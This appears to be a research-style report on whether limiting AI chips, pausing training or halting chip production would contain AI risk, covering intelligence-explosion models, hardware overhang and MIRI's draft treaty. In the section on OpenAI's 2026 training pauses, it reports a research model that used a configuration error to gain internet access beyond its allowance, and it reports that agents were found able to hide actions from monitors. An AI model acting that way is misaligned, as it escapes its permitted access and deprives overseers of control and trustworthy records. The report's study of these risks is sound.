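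We can convert these gains into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). A 27-fold gain would then raise the index by 21 points, and a gain of 4 to 7 times would raise it by 9 to 13. The index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so three years of better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would bring roughly 8 to 18 months of progress at that pace. Using more of the stock for a single training run could add about two years of progress, by the earlier estimate.

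### Could AI researchers make up for the missing chips?

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without new hardware. If this is possible, a fixed stock of chips offers far less protection than one would infer from the last few figures.

A developer such as OpenAI probably has enough chips to fully automate its AI research, but it lacks a model that can do the whole job. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* defines full automation of AI research as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. If a person thinks at 9 tokens per second, replacing 1,000 researchers this way takes about 8 million tokens per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 8,000 H100e for that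 with short prompts and 400,000 in the worst case, with long prompts. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The dispute is about how much all this extra labour would achieve with the same number of chips for experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is

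research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table keeps compute at 1 and increases only the labour.

| Labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, so with a fixed stock of chips, adding researchers, however able, can raise research effort only up to a limit. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and better planning or smaller experiments can take the place of more chips.

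Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if compute and research labor are substitutes, an explosion happens when λ is greater than β, meaning that extra effort helps more than the growing difficulty of ideas hurts. The two values seem to be nearly equal, so the evidence doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen. If compute and labor are complements, an explosion happens only if ideas get so much easier to find as methods improve that a constant number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

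To estimate σ, they collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily swap labour for compute, they should use much more compute per employee when labour becomes relatively more expensive. The data gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. At that value, a 10% rise in the relative price of labour goes with 28% more compute per employee.

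But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those have required more compute as the models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

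These opposite answers come from the same 27 weak data points. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, which would make the ratio of research to training nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

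In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson had already argued that compute would be a weaker bottleneck than such models suggest. He was replying to an Epoch AI argument that used a σ of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. He calculates that this value would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed, no matter how many superhuman researchers worked on it. He thinks a limit below ten times is implausible and expects either a limit above 30 times or none.

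Davidson points out that the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that raising everyone at a company to the level of its best researcher would make progress about six times as fast. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

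He responds to the point about near-frontier experiments by arguing that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This supports his view well only if the measured progress came from research. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of it came from larger runs, measured progress could have stayed steady even while research was becoming less productive.

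Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. If effective compute tripled each year, that increase would take more than ten years. Data could be another bottleneck, but Forethought replies that software progress includes reaching the same capability with less data as well as less compute.

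Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much more research gets done each time AI improves. They multiply three numbers:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at 1 because both have grown about threefold a year
- how much research effort increases for each point on the capabilities index
- how many points the index gains when effective compute grows by a factor of *e*, which is 6.5

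If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even if the number of chips and human researchers stays constant. That requires each point to increase research effort by at least 15%.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. At the start of that period AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That works out to 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one part of research.

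The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to 9%, about the same as the estimate. At the 2.1-fold rate of Gundlach and colleagues, it rises to 23%. The 9% estimate is also an average, and recent improvements may have contributed more. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have contributed a 19% gain.

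Even if AI's help with research isn't enough to cause an explosion, it could still speed up progress. If each point adds 9% to research effort, the three-year gain on a fixed stock would be about 8 to 12 times, instead of 4 to 7 times. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as programming and mathematics. Many hacking tasks are also easy to check this way, so cyber risk could rise faster than overall capability.

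A newer model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two effects of better technology. It gets more research out of each chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. But the model leaves out bottlenecks in computing power for training and experiments, so it can't be used to tell whether a fixed stock of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion.

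### The same capability on fewer chips

Better algorithms also change who can build a dangerous model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects. Everyone gets a better model from the chips they have, so the developers with the most chips are usually the first to reach a new capability. As algorithms improve further, that capability takes less compute to reproduce, so more people can afford it.

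The example in the table is a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as the largest models of 2026. The table shows how many H100e a developer would need to reach it in a 90-day training run at 30% utilisation.

| Yearly saving | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 217,000 | 72,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 16 times | 217,000 | 14,000 | 850 | 53 |

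At $2 per hour for each H100e, the run would cost about $940 million today. After three years, the same capability would cost $35 million at the slower rate, which many companies and governments could afford, or about $230,000 at the faster rate, which a small criminal group could afford. MIRI's 16-fold rate fits this question better than it fits the frontier, because it measures catching up. But nobody knows whether the savings would continue for three years, especially if developers of the strongest models stopped others from copying their output.

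How long a smaller developer takes to catch up depends on the difference in chips:

delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly saving)

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 4.2 years behind if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and 1.7 years behind if it grows 16-fold each year. If nobody can buy new chips, the follower can't shorten that delay by adding chips. The leader has that long to discover what a new capability can do and help others prepare for it, if it looks for the danger and shares what it finds.

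This diffusion could be slower if most improvements work best in very large training runs, because small developers would then gain less from them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the companies with the most computing power have benefited most. MIRI's results suggest that distillation and better training after pretraining have recently more than offset small developers' disadvantage, at least on benchmarks.

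A model that needs fewer chips is also easier to steal, hide and copy. The 10-trillion-parameter model considered earlier would need eight servers just to hold its weights. If training became 27 times as efficient and the saving were split between model size and training data according to the Chinchilla rule, an equally capable model would have about a fifth as many parameters and fit on two servers. An escaped AI system or a thief would then have much less data to move and many more places to run the model.

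## Would halting AI development or chip production remove the risk from chips already built?

Neither halt would remove the risk from chips already built. If developers stopped training new models while factories kept making chips, the stock would grow, and anyone who resumed training later could use far more hardware than developers have today. If the factories stopped instead, about 62% of the installed chips would still work after five years at the failure rate estimated earlier, and existing models could keep running on them. Either halt could still reduce the danger by delaying stronger models or limiting the number of model copies that can run. To control the chips already built, governments would have to find them and check what their owners run on them.

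### What people mean by hardware overhang

The main worry about pausing AI development is hardware overhang. In 2018, AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defined it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Owners could then switch their chips to the new software, and the first powerful AI system would soon have many copies. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

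Researchers also use the term in other ways, which Zach Stein-Perlman has collected. Some mean only that enough hardware for human-level AI exists. This definition is uninformative unless they also specify the algorithm, because a gaming PC might be enough with a good enough one. Others mean that researchers may be one or two insights away from building such AI with much less computation than today's largest training runs use, but nobody can check that in advance.

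An older usage refers to the many copies of a finished model that its training cluster can run, as in the Llama 3 example. Stein-Perlman points out in a comment on the AI Impacts blog that a single training run could therefore take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's weights being able to run many copies.

Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, uses "overhang" to mean the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by training with more compute, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. This is the most useful meaning for judging a pause.

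### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years and then lift the ban all at once. If the stock of chips triples each year, as it did in 2025, it grows ninefold during the ban, from the reference stock of 20 million H100e to 180 million. A developer with the same share of the stock as before can then start a run nine times as large as its last one. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability, and society less time to adjust.

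The jump would not cancel the whole pause, though. Effective compute at the frontier has recently grown about 15-fold a year, so

years of progress regained = ln(gain during the pause) ÷ ln 15

The table applies this to a two-year pause. The last row starts from the 50 to 55 million H100e expected at the end of 2026 and adds as many chips each year as were added in 2026.

| What continues during the pause | Gain in effective compute | Years regained | Net delay in years |
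|---|---|---|---|
| Chips triple each year, algorithms improve threefold a year | 81 times | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Chips triple each year, no research | 9 times | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Chips grow 2.5-fold a year, no research | 6.3 times | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Chip production stays at its 2026 level, no research | 2.3 times | 0.3 | 1.7 |

A ban on large training runs that lets research continue therefore causes little delay, and it produces the sharpest jump when it ends. If developers then took six months to prepare and train the next model, 1.6 years of progress would arrive in that time, about three times the usual pace. They could regain even more by moving chips from other work to that training run.

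If AI development paused, chips may not keep accumulating at the old rate. AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, so a pause could reduce orders and the money for designing new chips. But a reader of AI Impacts replied that computing power may be AI's main bottleneck and will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. Companies would also want chips to run existing models. The rate of accumulation would depend heavily on whether buyers expect the pause to end.

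Developers might also be unable to use nine times the hardware straight away. In Stein-Perlman's two simple models of progress, developers either catch up with where they would have been without the pause or continue at the old rate from where they stopped. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. For example, a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if the developer had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. A pause also interrupts other things that contribute to progress, such as revenue, data from users, skilled recruits and AI tools that help with research.

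To distinguish between the models, he suggests asking how much weaker a training run of GPT-4's size would have been in 2018. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run using 2018 methods would have been equivalent to a 2023 run 1/243 its size. Only a very large amount of extra hardware could make up for that much missing research.

Some critics of compute limits worry instead that researchers who can't get more chips might look harder for efficient methods, and that some of those methods might work even better at large scale once the limit ended. Stein-Perlman doubts this because he guesses that developers don't trade the two kinds of progress off against each other. Neither side has much direct evidence.

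### Has this happened with other technologies?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which something outside a field stopped its progress, the field's main input kept improving, and the field then caught up. He checked several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden progress, and found no good example.

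The closest case was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and jet engines became widely available to private buyers after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years, but they didn't quite return to the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Pursuing the record was also a hobby on which people spent at most tens of millions of dollars, so nobody had a strong reason to fit a jet engine sooner.

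Progress in optical cables paused and then quickly returned to its trend, as an overhang would predict. But the pause had a technical cause, since engineers had to make three changes at once to get the next generation working. The United States did ban alcohol production from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger found no figures for production costs before and after the ban. People drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In the discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, he allowed that the American navy between the world wars might be another partial case, though the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

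This is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because only technologies that an outside event stopped can test the idea, and Heninger discusses just a handful of those. None of them depends on its main input as directly as AI depends on computing power. His search is a good reason not to treat a jump as the normal result of a pause, but it can't rule one out for AI.

Heninger also questions whether governments would lift a ban all at once. The coalition that won the ban would still exist when the ban was due to expire, while the industry would have less money and influence. American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the suspension a year later with strict guidelines, and regulation is still tighter than before 1974. Investors and students may also have moved to other fields by the time a ban ends.

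However, a court could strike down the ban, or a government could repeal it after a rival country made a sudden advance. Stein-Perlman recommends that lawmakers plan from the start for the end of any limit, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety tests for large training runs.

Evasion could produce a jump too, and it gets easier as chips accumulate. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 217,000 H100e, or 1.1% of the reference stock. If the stock tripled each year for two years, the same run would take 0.12% of it, so inspectors could account for 99.8% of the world's chips and still miss enough for such a run.

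### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its frontier training in 2026, a small example of a halt in AI development. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and lasted two weeks. It covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while smaller training runs continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also suspended research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

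Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept rising, and was 21% higher in the quarter to 25 October than in the quarter before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. By the earlier estimate, Nvidia delivered about 6.4 million H100e that quarter. At that rate, it delivered 770,000 every 11 days, nearly half of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

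These figures don't show that demand would continue through a long ban. Customers had probably ordered most of the chips well before the pauses, and they had little reason to cancel over a short stop at one company. The pauses were also too brief to create an overhang. The world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, which is less than 3% in 11 days.

OpenAI did not switch off all its chips either. At $2 per hour for each H100e, idling all the chips it had in December 2025 for 11 days would have cost about $920 million. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the cost of the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack at only $4 million to $15 million, though the total cost of the incident is unknown.

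After the pauses, OpenAI kept tighter limits on internet access and now has AI models monitor more of its training and testing, which fits Heninger's point that restrictions often outlast a temporary ban. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, so the same chips do about 17% less of that work. Outsiders had not confirmed all the repairs when training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. By late October, the two groups still hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes.

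### How long would the chips last if production stopped?

If chip production stopped, the number of running chips would still grow at first. As of September 2026, buyers had received 8 to 14 million H100e that probably weren't running yet. Installing them would increase the operational stock by 25% to 54% over the following months. Chips in warehouses and partly finished chips could add to that.

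After that, the stock would shrink as chips failed:

surviving share after *t* years = (1 − yearly failure rate)^*t*

The earlier estimate of 9% a year is a worst case for fairly new chips, so the table also shows a lower failure rate. It includes a higher rate too, because old chips may fail more often.

| Yearly failure rate | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
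| 4.5% | 91% | 79% | 63% | 15 years |
| 9% | 83% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

If the stock loses 9% a year, the 20 million H100e would fall to about 12.5 million in five years and to 2 million, roughly the stock of early 2024, in 24 years. Those 2 million could still perform a 90-day training run of 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 18 times the size of Grok 4's, if somebody could use them all together.

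If chip production stopped, owners would retire old chips for economic reasons more slowly, because there would be no newer ones to replace them. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's overhead, which costs 14 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It rents for around $2 an hour, so it would be worth running even if rents fell by 90%, and a shortage would more likely push them up.

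Spare parts could become a bigger problem. If chips fail independently at 9% a year, only about 2% of eight-chip servers would still have all eight working after five years. A rack of 72 would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting through one year without a chip failing. Owners would have to take working chips from broken machines or run servers and racks with chips missing. That would be much easier if factories still made power supplies, cables and network switches. If the halt also covered those parts, or the memory stacks inside each package, many working chips could become unusable long before they failed.

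If a stop left out some countries, their production might not be enough to replace the chips that fail. Huawei made about 530,000 H100e in 2025, less than a third of the 1.8 million that the reference stock would lose in the first year. But China's share of the world's computing power would rise, which would make other governments reluctant to stop on their own.

A production stop would mainly prevent growth. Of the 40 million H100e delivered by September 2026, about 33 million would still work two years later, whereas two more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would bring the total to 250 million. Like the smaller stock considered earlier, a stop would limit automation but do almost nothing to stop a criminal who needs one chip. Better algorithms would also easily offset the losses, since a 10% improvement each year makes up for 9% of the chips failing.

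### What different proposals assume about existing chips

The simplest limits, such as American export rules for China, apply only to new sales and leave buyers with the chips they already have. This may seem unimportant in a fast-growing market. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up only about 6% of it after three years.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the stock. The arithmetic supports them. At a 9% annual failure rate, 15 million of the 20 million H100e would still work after three years. If 1% of those were gathered in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 130 days.

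A registration scheme for large clusters would cover both old and new chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 22,000 H100e, which draw around 24 megawatts. Sites of that size are few and hard to hide, so governments could ask owners to register them and report large runs in advance. But developers could get around the rule by linking several smaller sites, and smaller clusters will come to matter as algorithms improve.

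The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI covers much smaller clusters. It is meant to delay superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training, restricts some research and puts every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster.

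Fewer of the newer chips are needed to exceed the limit. By 8-bit speed, a single server with eight B200s comes to 18 H100e and two Rubins come to nearly 18, so either would be over the limit. Household computers would stay well below it, since an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs.

The draft limits training as well as clusters. The table shows what each amount of training takes at 30% utilisation, with Grok 4 for comparison. Post-training here means further training of an existing model.

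| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | H100e for a 90-day run | Time on 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10²² | approval and monitoring | 2 | 12 days |
| above 10²³ | ban on post-training | 22 | 4 months |
| above 10²⁴ | ban on all training | 217 | 3.3 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | – | 108,000 | 1,700 years |

Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster the draft allows would need more than three years to reach the level at which it bans all training. That level is below the compute used to train existing open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low.

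To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would suspect each other of hiding chips. They also doubt that governments could verify chips remotely, since an owner could refuse to install the software update that adds the checks. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm that a facility was running approved models and not training new ones.

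The draft doesn't require owners to destroy their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a short breakout time, the time a country would need to build a dangerous AI after deciding to break the agreement. A country with a million H100e could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 days. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this so that people could keep using existing AI, and because they thought governments would be more likely to accept the agreement.

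That choice also leaves much of the present danger. The draft focuses on training, and Scher and colleagues write that governments would need to control inference as well once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running. They published it in November 2025, before OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. If a model like Astra can already cause such harm, the draft's main limits came too late to stop it from being trained, though monitored facilities would make controls on inference easier to add.

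### What would such an agreement cost, and could it work?

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Nvidia alone has promised to spend $390 billion on supplies and capacity, much of it committed on the assumption that growth will continue. The world would also lose any benefits from stronger general models. The draft allows specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, but these might not replace the lost benefits. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away or fairly safe would find these sacrifices hard to justify. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them.

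They respond similarly to the worry about authoritarian government. They concede that central control of chips and surveillance of researchers could help a repressive state, but argue that a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might put far more power in the hands of one to ten people. This argument also holds only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement.

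Enforcement looks harder for small clusters than for large ones. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than two or three home car chargers, so electricity records won't reveal them. The roughly 660,000 H100e that smugglers had probably brought into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for 41,000 clusters of that size. By the draft's calculations, a single hidden cluster is not very dangerous, so the coalition could tolerate missing some. But it would have to notice if someone began collecting them in one place or linking them over a network, so the draft restricts research on training across distant sites.

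Countries could also refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, it would take perhaps a couple of years for someone else to catch up. MIRI argues that a coalition could hold back the remaining countries if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence. The threat might deter a small state, but it would be much less credible against a nuclear power.

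The limit on clusters would also weaken over time. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the time 16 H100e need to repeat Grok 4's training would fall from 1,700 years to 2.3 years after six years of progress. The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring these is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so they hope interviews and whistleblowers could reveal most violations.

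That restriction is more urgent if small clusters benefit from new algorithms as much as large ones do. Gundlach and colleagues' results for small models imply a gain of at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 16 years of progress, rather than six, before 16 H100e could repeat Grok 4's training in 2.3 years. But a single discovery that worked well on small clusters could make this possible sooner, with little warning.
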